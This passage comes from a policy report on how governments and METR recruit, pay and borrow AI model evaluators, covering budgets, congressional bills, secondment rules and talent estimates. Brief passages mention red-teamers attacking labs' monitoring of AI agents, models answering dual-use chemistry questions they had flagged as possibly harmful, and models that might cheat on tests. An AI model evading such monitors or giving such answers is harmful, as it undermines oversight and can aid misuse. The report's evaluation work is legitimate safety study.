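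Contractors have real freedom over pay, but since 2014 Congress has limited how much of each employee's pay the government will reimburse on new contracts. The limit started at $487,000 and rises with wages. It would cover most of METR's current pay range for evaluation work, but would not match what the labs offer once shares are included.

In practice these centres may pay much less. The proposal compares the full version of the laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which has to cover offices, equipment and support as well as salaries. The average includes many people who aren't senior engineers, but it suggests that escaping the pay caps only helps if someone also funds higher salaries.

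The smaller version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which is more than CAISI's whole appropriation. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to go from announcement to launch, long enough for a new generation of frontier models to be released and superseded. For the National Cybersecurity centre, NIST published its first notice in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014.

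### Buying tests from outside

CAISI can get outside help more quickly through an agreement with an evaluation company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark produced under an agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests and supplies data to AI developers. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified that a question might have harmful uses.

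This arrangement is a research agreement, under which an agency can contribute staff time and facilities but can't pay its partner. CAISI therefore got a benchmark without buying one, but it depends on Scale finding the work worthwhile. The first result came 20 months after the February 2025 announcement. Scale isn't fully independent, since Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025.

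CAISI can also outsource more routine work. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST asked which companies could host and run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for CAISI's evaluations. This was a market survey, not yet a contract. Hosting is still sensible to outsource, because keeping servers running takes less knowledge of dangerous capabilities than deciding what to test.

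The Institute for Law & AI suggests contracts that keep experts on retainer for a crisis, and agreements with several companies that an agency can call on at short notice. It warns that these agreements take a long time to set up and probably won't fill all the gaps.

Another proposal would fund evaluation through industry fees instead of government money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit outside auditors and assign them to AI companies. Labs would no longer choose their own auditors, but the fees would be opt-in, so a lab could decline to take part.

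### What the agency still has to know

None of these routes removes the need for experts inside the government. Before an agency can set up a contractor-run centre, federal rules require it to show that it has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists expects an expanded CAISI to provide that expertise for the National AI Laboratory.

DualChem shows what such expertise involves. CAISI chose to test chemistry, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. For that, CAISI needs a chemist who can tell whether a correct answer would really help a novice or only repeat a textbook. It also needs someone skilled in elicitation, who can check whether Scale elicited each model's full capability.

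An agency also needs a statistician. If the 600 questions are a fair sample of the subject, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so a model that scores 65% may be no less capable than one that scores 67%. Without someone to point this out, the agency could easily approve one model and hold back another because of random variation in their scores.

An agency should also be able to rerun some of a contractor's tests and read the transcripts. Otherwise it can't tell whether a model cheated or the contractor stopped too early. All this takes fewer people than building and running every test in-house, but they need the scarcest combinations of skills, so even with outsourcing the government still has to fill the jobs that are hardest to hire for.

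### What parity would cost

Suppose CAISI wanted 50 evaluators on $500,000 each, roughly the top of METR's range for evaluation work. Their salaries would come to $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Pensions, health insurance, payroll taxes and computing would be extra.

The table compares lower salaries too, and sets each total against CAISI's current appropriation and the two amounts that members of Congress have proposed.

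**Annual salaries for 50 evaluators**

| Salary each | Total | Share of $10m | Share of $20m | Share of $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200, CAISI's top advertised salary | $9.9m | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| $250,600, the 2025 limit with bonuses | $12.5m | 125% | 63% | 13% |
| $394,500, the middle of METR's range for evaluation work | $19.7m | 197% | 99% | 20% |
| $500,000 | $25m | 250% | 125% | 25% |

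The first row shows that even at today's pay ceiling, 50 senior evaluators would use up almost all of the appropriation. CAISI has a small budget as well as low salaries. Higher salaries alone would leave it with a handful of well-paid people, while a bigger budget alone would pay for a larger team that METR could easily hire away.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" for federal budgets, and likely impossible under existing pay ceilings. At $500,000 each, 300 specialists would cost $150 million a year, more than anything Congress is considering for CAISI. But the Institute is describing a national crisis that requires experts across many fields, and routine testing needs far fewer people. Fifty evaluators at the same salary would cost $25 million, about 1.4% of NIST's fiscal 2026 budget of roughly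 $1.85 billion, which Congress could afford. The Institute's argument about the ceilings is stronger, because they would block these salaries even if Congress provided the money.

### The bills in Congress

Funding a pay proposal takes two steps. An authorisation bill permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and an appropriations bill then provides the money, though often less than that.

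The House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's $20 million bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), 29–0 in June 2026. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the yearly figure to $100 million but withdrew it, telling colleagues that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop. The increase also faced a House rule that, Transformer reports, stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

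The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June and later split into 11 bills. By mid-September, none of the bills that the Science Committee approved had reached a full House vote, though Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans wanted to pass the legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The version it describes includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

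Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters must start again in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning them in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting a related AI safety bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. A bigger CAISI budget has support in both parties, so the money has a reasonable chance of surviving the change in control, but it will probably come later than currently planned.

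The appropriators have been more cautious. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, 50% more than this year. But some of that must pay for a grant programme on the security of AI chips, and the same plan would cut NIST's overall budget by 30%. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own bill for committee debate in mid-November.

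More funding would not by itself raise the pay cap. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive rates, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. If all 15 received $250,600, their salaries would total $3.8 million a year, or 19% of the $20 million. That is affordable, and it might keep some senior people who would otherwise leave. But each would still earn at least $35,000 less than the lowest salary METR offers for evaluation work.

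## Is pay the main reason that posts stay unfilled?

Pay alone does not explain which employers struggle to hire evaluators. METR pays more than any of the public bodies and can raise more money, but its founder says it cannot find enough researchers. AISI pays much less but has built a technical team of more than 100. The AI Office has lost candidates because its hiring is slow. CAISI has little money for new posts and has had trouble keeping a director. Low pay probably hurts most when a public body wants an engineer whom several labs also want. For other posts, the small number of suitable people and how each body recruits seem to matter at least as much as pay.

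Some of the shortage of evaluators comes from a lack of funded posts rather than from vacancies. CAISI's appropriation is too small to pay for a team the size of AISI's, so most of the posts it would need for one don't exist.

### METR has the money but not the people

Beth Barnes said that METR would ideally be many times its present size and could raise the money for it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article based on a July 2026 visit to METR. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the talent shortage already limits how many questions METR can study, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be very happy to see ten times as many people in the field.

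METR's funding supports what Barnes says about money. In August, METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments, which would cover about 180 salaries for one year at the middle of its pay range for evaluation work. The money may have to last several years and pay for much else, but even spread over three years it would cover about 60 salaries a year, and METR had about 35 staff at the time.

METR has managed to hire some people. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" with helping the organisation recruit researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. A New York Times profile from April, republished as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, put its staff at 30, and by the summer it had about 35. Both numbers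 are round, but they suggest growth of about a sixth in a few months, which is respectable for most employers and slow only for one that wants to grow to several times its size.

METR's experience is also a weaker test of pay than it appears, because METR offers no shares. The midpoint of its salary range for evaluation work is about 70% of what senior Anthropic engineers report in salary and shares combined, and about 36% of what OpenAI's L5 engineers report. METR also raised its advertised pay during 2026, which suggests its managers think pay makes some difference.

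Hiring standards also matter, since METR could presumably fill its posts faster by accepting weaker candidates. A government that matched METR's salaries would still face a shortage if it wanted people of the same quality, though it would probably do better than it does now.

### AISI hired more people for less

Transformer reports that AISI began in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By July 2026 the technical team had grown to more than 100. Some recruits must have taken large pay cuts. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, now chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.

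AISI had several advantages unrelated to salaries. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Ministers freed it from much of the usual Whitehall procedure, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to "great startups within government". It can hire almost any nationality for technical posts. It is also in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, so someone who leaves a lab for AISI may not have to move.

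AISI evaluators can also see their work make a difference. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Leung, who runs AISI's technical work, also advises the prime minister on AI. That is a strong reason to join for someone who wants governments to understand the risks.

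AISI's record shows that a government can recruit a large technical team without matching the labs' pay, if it pays well by public-sector standards and offers good work. It doesn't show that pay is unimportant. Without the technical allowance, a mid-level engineer would earn about £62,000 instead of £110,000, and AISI might have hired far fewer engineers at that salary.

A headcount also doesn't show how many posts stayed empty, how many candidates turned AISI down or how many recruits soon left. The team's net growth has slowed too, from about 90 technical people in its first two years to perhaps ten or so in the third, although "over 100" could mean the increase was larger.

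### Slow hiring at the AI Office

The AI Office pays the least of the four, and pay was one of the problems Transformer found there in September 2025. But hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Higher pay might persuade a few candidates to wait, but faster decisions would keep more of them and cost almost nothing.

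The EU also recruits from a smaller pool. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance its 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an unstated political preference, not a formal rule. Balancing nationalities can slow a search for someone with very specific skills. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said the pool of European AI talent was already very small. Many people in it move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

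The vacancies included senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. Nine months later the post was still empty, and the safety unit had no permanent head. This probably made junior posts harder to fill, since a good researcher will want to know who will set the research agenda.

The Office missed its target. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In mid-2026, half a year after that deadline, it had just over 140. If those counts are close to exact, it had grown by roughly 15 people, fewer than half the number it planned to recruit. Departures may account for some of the difference.

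Low pay did not keep everyone away. The AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. At least two people went the other way in 2025, from the AI Office to AISI. AISI offered a chance of better pay but also a bigger research team, and it is unclear from the moves alone which of these attracted them.

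**Growth at three of the four bodies**

| Body | Earlier count | Later count | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | About 90 (August 2025) | Over 100 (July 2026) | 11% or more in 11 months |
| AI Office, all staff | Over 125 (September 2025) | Over 140 (mid-2026) | 12% in nine months |
| METR, all staff | About 30 (April 2026) | About 35 (summer 2026) | 17% in three or four months |

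METR, which pays the most, grew fastest in percentage terms but added the fewest people, so its figures can be used to argue either for or against pay being decisive. The periods also differ, so the table is better evidence that all three organizations could hire than that one of them was good at it.

### CAISI's year without a settled leader

At the start of 2026, CAISI's technical staff were widely considered among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI had at most about 80 people, if Transformer was comparing it with AISI's full staff of about 250.

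In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, as the new head of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

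Chris Fall was leading CAISI by then. He appears to be the successor who resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI has had no permanent director since then, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had also lost staff during the year, though the Associated Press does not say how many or why.

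The only well-documented effect on recruitment is the loss of Burns. CAISI had found an experienced lab researcher willing to take a public job, the kind of person governments say they can't attract, but he was removed for political reasons within a week, which no salary increase would have prevented.

Everything else is conjecture, although some of it is quite plausible. A researcher with an offer from a lab might hesitate to join a body that has lost two directors in a year. The halt to published assessments could matter even more, because researchers build their reputations on published work and an evaluator whose reports stay inside the government has less to show the next employer. Staff may have left for those reasons, for better pay, or because they disagreed with the administration.

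Transformer suggests that a law setting out CAISI's role might bring stability and help it attract more talent. That is a reasonable guess, but the recruitment data needed to test it are missing, such as the number of qualified applicants before and after April and the reasons people gave for turning down offers. Some people also told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That could attract evaluators who want to influence decisions, as long as the White House actually used their results. Earlier in the year, CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6.

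### What makes up for a lower salary

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the fullest explanation from someone who took a public job. He had worked on machine learning for ten years, leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, before joining the institute in April 2024. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate when competition pushed them to hurry. He also expected to have more influence at AISI than on a lab's safety team because so few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice.

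Irving's other reasons were more personal. Safety work at a lab can also speed up AI development. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At AISI he was relieved to do work he felt sure was good overall. He also enjoyed working with civil servants and diplomats as well as other scientists.

Irving never mentions pay. He may have cared little about it, or he may have left it out because the post is also meant to recruit, and ends by inviting readers to apply. Someone with a decade in the industry may also find a pay cut easier to accept than a 28-year-old with student debt. Accounts like his come only from people who took the job, and not from researchers who looked at AISI's salary and stayed at a lab, so they cannot show how many more people a higher salary would attract.

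Choices between actual offers are better evidence. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI (The Indian Express, *‘We need more time’*, 2026). He said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but left because he thought the stakes were high. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR at about the same time because he wanted to inform the public about the risks from outside the companies (Rai, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, 2026). Both men probably gave up valuable shares or the chance of them. But METR is a nonprofit that pays close to a lab salary, so neither case shows whether they would have moved to AISI for £110,000.

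Research on public-sector recruitment suggests that pay can affect how motivated applicants are. In the Mexican experiment described earlier, a higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less public-spirited. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what candidates for a new village health job in Uganda expected to earn. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled, but they discouraged the most socially motivated people, who tended to stay longer and perform better. Because the job was new, candidates seem to have treated the pay as a clue to what the work was for.

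AISI has less reason to worry about this. Even a £30,000 raise would leave its mid-level engineers well below the bottom of the labs' senior range in Europe, so people who mainly want money would still go elsewhere. The Ugandan result is more relevant to a government that tried to match the labs' pay completely, though villagers choosing a health job are in a very different position from engineers choosing between a ministry and OpenAI.

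Access to unreleased models also attracts candidates, but labs can offer more of it than governments can. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes a run of economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests that access "may be even more tempting than money". He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of a US professor in these fields. Since the professors gained both better access and better pay, we can't tell from their moves which mattered more.

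Outside evaluators are gaining access closer to that of lab employees. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, except for a few narrow categories of confidential information. Researchers no longer have to work for a lab to study it from the inside. AISI can also offer work on unreleased models, but only while the labs agree to provide them and the White House doesn't object. A public body that relies on access to make up for low pay could lose that advantage quickly.

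### How many suitable people are there?

Nobody has a good count of the people who could become evaluators. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues made the most careful attempt at a partial count in *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). They looked for machine-learning researchers in consulting firms, which they thought might employ capable people whom nobody had asked to work on AI safety.

The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. LinkedIn listed about 3.27 million employees at those firms, too many to review individually, so two reviewers rated a sample of 585 CVs by hand, marking whether each person met a definition of technical machine-learning research talent. The researchers used these ratings to choose and test keyword filters and language-model classifiers, then combined the results in a statistical model to estimate how many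 such people each firm employed.

The study's central estimate is 1,121 people, about one in 2,900 employees, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. The study found nobody who met the definition at 126 of the firms, while 81 firms accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total. A recruiter would therefore do much better to contact a few promising firms than to advertise to the whole industry.

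Even the wide range may understate the uncertainty. In tests, the method recognised 79% of the people who met the definition and wrongly flagged about 7% of those who didn't. Across 3.27 million people, that error rate would produce around 240,000 false positives, more than 200 times the final estimate. The statistical model avoids this by including assumptions about how rare people who meet the definition are in consultancies, and its estimate depends heavily on them. When the researchers tried the same method on Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, the central estimate was just nine machine-learning researchers. They acknowledge that this is implausible and that the assumptions suited consultancies, not labs.

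A practical trial gives more direct evidence that some firms can do the work. The researchers contacted 97 companies, including many outside the main sample, and received 20 applications. Eight companies then spent three days extending an existing codebase with a method for making a model forget certain knowledge. Three scored above 90%, and the researchers recommended them for technical safety work. They recommended two others conditionally and rejected three.

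Five of the eight companies succeeded, but with so few companies, the true success rate for similar applicants could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. The companies also volunteered for the trial and could choose which staff to use. Multiplying the estimated 1,121 people by five-eighths would therefore be meaningless, because that estimate counts individuals, most of whom didn't volunteer.

The trial also showed that even the very capable firms wanted an outside expert, such as a senior AI safety researcher, to decide what the work should achieve and direct the research. METR and the governments already find this kind of expert the hardest to hire.

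The central estimate is more than five times the roughly 200 people who test frontier models at AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and METR, but the low end of the range is only about a quarter more than 200. The people counted in the estimate already have jobs, and a consultancy may charge more for them than a government would pay an employee. Two firms in the trial worked for free, and the others quoted from $45 to $350 an hour. At 1,800 hours a year, the top rate would come to $630,000, more than METR pays most of its evaluators.

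Training programmes produce new researchers slowly. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains researchers in AI safety. Schons and colleagues put its output at several hundred scholars since 2021. If 500 people completed it in five years, that would be 100 a year for the entire field. Some would choose theoretical research, others would join labs, and some would lack the citizenship or residence that a government requires. A programme of that size could regularly supply AISI with applicants but could not staff several expanding public bodies at once.

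### Who else wants them

Labs compete to hire evaluators for their own safety teams, as the offers to Engels show. Demand for outside evaluators is rising too. If the six METR researchers embedded at Anthropic work there full time, they account for about 17% of the staff METR had in the summer. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Six companies signed the White House accord on outside evaluation in September. If each wanted six embedded researchers, they would need 36 people, about as many as METR employed in the summer.

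Embedded work adds to what METR already does. During 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR also provides technical assistance to the AI Office and works with AISI. Governments that can't hire their own evaluators therefore partly rely on the same 35 or so people as the labs.

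New laws will add to the demand for evaluators. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers that applies from 2028, and Congress is considering a bill that would require outside audits of large developers. The Great American AI Act would make CAISI responsible for licensing the auditors. CAISI would then need people who can judge an auditor's work, and it would compete with the auditors to hire them.

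*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the European Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two units that do most of this work have 71 people, and about 40 more posts are due in 2027, which would still leave them about 49 short. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but Christoph thinks that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

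### Whether one body's recruit is another's loss

How much a hire adds to independent testing depends on where the recruit comes from. When Grosse-Holz moved from AISI in London to the AI Office in Brussels, the total number of experts in public bodies did not change. A lab engineer who joins a public body adds to independent testing, even if the move weakens the lab's own safety team. A new PhD graduate or a software engineer from another industry adds the most, but someone has to spend time training them first.

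People in AI safety disagree about whether METR has drained talent from the rest of the field. Those who think it hasn't argue that few of its staff had worked full time in technical AI safety before joining, and that the labs, above all Anthropic, have taken far more of the experienced researchers. METR's hires from PhD programmes in 2026 fit that account.

Critics reply that many METR staff had spent years in the field as students, research fellows or grant-makers, and would probably be doing related work elsewhere if METR didn't exist. They also object to counting only technical jobs, because people who can start organisations or explain the risks to politicians are also scarce.

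The two sides are counting different things. A recruit's last job is easy to check, but what is lost by hiring them depends on what they would otherwise have done, which is guesswork. The critics are right that a recruit without a safety job may still have been headed for one. But their argument applies to any employer in a small field, including AISI, and it doesn't show that the other work would have been more useful. Benton and Engels are harder cases for METR, because both left full-time safety jobs at labs. Whether that was a loss depends on who one thinks needed them more, a lab's safety team or an outside evaluator.

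METR has also found a way to help other evaluators that doesn't require hiring. In 2026 it released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and the intended users include at least one government unit. Engineers at public bodies can spend more time on the tests if they don't have to build such a system from scratch.

METR's president, Chris Painter, is more optimistic about supply than Barnes. He told Business Insider that clear government or industry rules might persuade more lab employees to join METR, even though it doesn't offer shares, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He may be right that people would take the work more seriously if companies had to act on the results. But a legal duty to get an audit creates demand on a fixed date, whether or not the auditors are ready. Under the Illinois law, an engineer who starts learning the work at the end of 2026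 has little more than a year before 2028 begins, and someone at METR or a similar organization would have to take time away from testing to teach them.

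## What can secondments, fellowships and short appointments supply?

A government that can't match a lab's pay for a whole career may still be able to recruit an evaluator for a year or two. In his July 2026 testimony to Congress, the White House's Michael Kratsios called for an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty" testing AI models, FedScoop reports. These are fixed periods of government service for people whose careers are mainly elsewhere. Governments also use secondments, in which people work for another organisation and then return to their original employer, and fellowships, which outside funders often pay for.

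Short postings can attract people who would never take a permanent public job. But American law makes it easiest to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and hardest to borrow them from AI labs. Most large fellowship schemes also place people who build software or advise on policy, and very few who test models.

### Why borrow people?

The Institute for Law & AI argues for short service in emergencies, but most of its reasons also apply to routine testing. AI changes so quickly that the people working on the newest models usually have the most current knowledge, and most of them work outside government. Borrowing them also lets the government avoid adding permanent salaries and ask for biologists one year and cyber specialists the next.

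The argument that short appointments bring in current knowledge is strongest for people coming from labs. An engineer who left a lab last month knows how it trains and monitors its latest models. Most of that knowledge is out of date after four years in government, though this happens more slowly at AISI because evaluators there keep working with unreleased models.

A fixed term also limits what the recruit gives up. A senior Anthropic engineer earning the $563,000 in salary and shares described earlier would lose about $366,000 by spending a year at CAISI on its top advertised salary. The loss is large, but someone can plan for it because it has an end date, unlike the loss from a permanent move.

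Some people who leave government after a short appointment may return later. In *US Tech Force*, LawAI suggests that the White House let people who complete a federal technology posting apply for other government jobs without competing against the public. It favours keeping that right open for three years, so that they could work in industry for a while and then return.

### Who can come, and who pays

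Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a federal agency can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. The person must have worked for their employer for at least 90 days. The agency and the employer negotiate how much of the salary the agency covers, which may be all, part or none. A foundation can reimburse the employer. An assignment can last two years, with one extension of up to two more. The borrowed expert can lead a project but can't supervise federal employees.

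A METR researcher on $400,000 could therefore spend two years at CAISI while METR kept paying the same salary. The Institute for Law & AI names METR and Redwood Research among the organisations likely to qualify. But this would mostly move an evaluator from one small team to another. CAISI would add more to the supply of evaluators by borrowing a university biologist or a computer security researcher who doesn't already test frontier models.

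Companies can't lend staff under the Act. The exclusion also covers public benefit corporations, which are businesses with a stated social purpose, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

An agency can instead bring in a lab employee as an expert or consultant. The employee can waive government pay and stay on the lab's payroll. However, the rules don't allow experts to do the work of regular employees or cover staff shortages. CAISI could ask a lab engineer to advise on designing a new cyber test, but not to fill a vacant evaluator post. In 2025, an agency that chose to pay an expert could offer at most about $163,000 a year, well below CAISI's top salary.

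A lab engineer who wants to run tests at CAISI must take a federal job. This could be a term appointment, which usually lasts one to four years, or a time-limited post in the excepted service. In both cases the agency pays the full salary within the normal limits. Even if the lab grants unpaid leave, the engineer takes the same pay cut during the posting as in a permanent federal job.

The Pentagon gets round this with a talent exchange that can take people from private companies for limited terms. Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI posts in other agencies. The Institute for Law & AI proposes either creating a new hiring authority or opening the IPA to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. Either change would help CAISI more than another early-career fellowship, because it would reach the people who are hard to recruit mainly because of pay.

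NIST can also host guest researchers, who work there without becoming federal employees. Their home employer or a grant usually pays them, though NIST sometimes contributes. When CAISI invited people to work with it in December 2025, it listed guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs and collaborations with nonprofits.

British rules are looser. A secondee from a company, university or charity normally stays on the home employer's contract, and the two organisations agree how to split the cost. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a post lasting 12 to 24 months as a temporary appointment, a secondment or a loan (the civil service term for borrowing an official from another department). Departments can appoint people without open competition for up to two years, so a secondee who wants to stay longer generally has to apply through one.

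The European Commission can use seconded national experts, who mostly come from national governments. The home employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission adds a daily living allowance. Secondments normally last no more than four years in total. Because the salary is not set by the EU's rigid pay scale, a national cyber agency could lend the AI Office an engineer whom the Office could not afford to hire. But few national governments have evaluators to spare.

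**Ways to bring in evaluators temporarily**

| Arrangement | Who can come | Who pays the salary | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US IPA assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and research centres | Agency, lender or both | Two years, plus up to two more |
| NIST guest researcher | Outside researchers | Usually the home employer or a grant | Varies with the agreement |
| US expert or consultant | Anyone, including lab staff | Agency, up to about $163,000 (2025), or home employer | Can't do regular employees' work |
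| US term appointment | People eligible for federal jobs | Agency | Usually one to four years |
| UK secondment | Employees of outside organisations | Home employer, host or both | 12 to 24 months in AISI's 2024 notice |
| EU seconded national expert | Mainly national officials | Home employer, with an allowance from the Commission | Usually four years |
| AI Office scientific panel | Independent experts | Members keep their main jobs | Part-time |

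Borrowing people can be slow. An IPA assignment typically takes three to six months to arrange and can take a year. An agency must confirm that a new lender is a nonprofit, and it can't do this until the lender has someone to send. The approval is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so a second assignment from the same lender should go faster.

Experts can serve on the AI Office's scientific panel without leaving their jobs. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that the panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would supply 720 days of work a year, only about as much as three or four full-time staff. Its value is probably that a specialist is available for almost any question, but it can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

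The Commission also named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, some 20 months after applications closed.

### What the main schemes offer

The largest scheme is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 with a goal of hiring 1,000 people. Most recruits are early in their careers and serve for one or two years. They earn $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The agency they join pays their salaries. Companies provide training and can nominate experienced managers, who take leave to work for the government.

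Tech Force has grown more slowly than OPM planned. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to reach 1,000 as early as March. By May the programme had made up to 200 hires, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If people continue to start at the rate since June, nearly 90 a month, Tech Force will reach 1,000 around May 2027.

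Tech Force has placed twice as many people in 11 months as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in a year (around 250), which is a decent result for a federal scheme. The problem for model testing is that, according to LawAI, the programme leans towards modernising the government's ageing computer systems. LawAI argues that AI evaluation would fit the programme's aims and might attract stronger applicants, because few jobs outside government offer the same national security work.

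CAISI could in principle take some of these recruits, since OPM names the Commerce Department among the participants, but it would have to pay them. Twenty fellows earning $150,000 each, the bottom of the range, would cost $3 million a year, or 30% of CAISI's appropriation. Mahmood proposes that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of every fellow's salary, enough for 1,000 people at that pay. CAISI's cost for the 20 would then fall to $2 million a year.

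Short appointments can also give people grades above their experience. Tech Force hires at GS-14, one of the highest federal grades, but someone familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lack the experience usual at that level. One early recruit had graduated from college the year before. A new graduate hired this way could earn $150,000 at CAISI, where pay for the frontier assessment post starts at $121,785. An evaluator with several years' experience might resent that, especially if they had to train the graduate.

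OPM has begun to run versions of Tech Force for particular employers, which may suit CAISI better than the general programme. NASA got one in March 2026. The Pentagon got its own in June, which Graham (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. Kupor says more are coming. A version for model testing could screen applicants for the skills evaluators need, whereas a general programme looks for good software engineers.

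Meta has given $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, for a fellowship inside DSIT, AISI's parent department. Fellows spend 12 months on secondment from a British employer. The scheme reimburses up to £85,000 of salary, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). At $1.33 to the pound, Meta's money would cover about eight fellows at the £85,000 maximum.

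The fellows don't work for AISI, though. The UK government placed the scheme in its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for civil servants. TechInformed reports that the fellows include academics from four universities and a data scientist from the Turing. They will build tools to help councils decide which roads to repair, and AI systems that defence and security teams can run offline. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* presents the scheme as a way to modernise services.

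The £85,000 limit suits a university lecturer better than a lab engineer. For an engineer on the £181,000 salary used in the earlier London example, the lab would have to pay the other £96,000. A company might do that to build good relations with the government, which is one reason critics worry about such arrangements.

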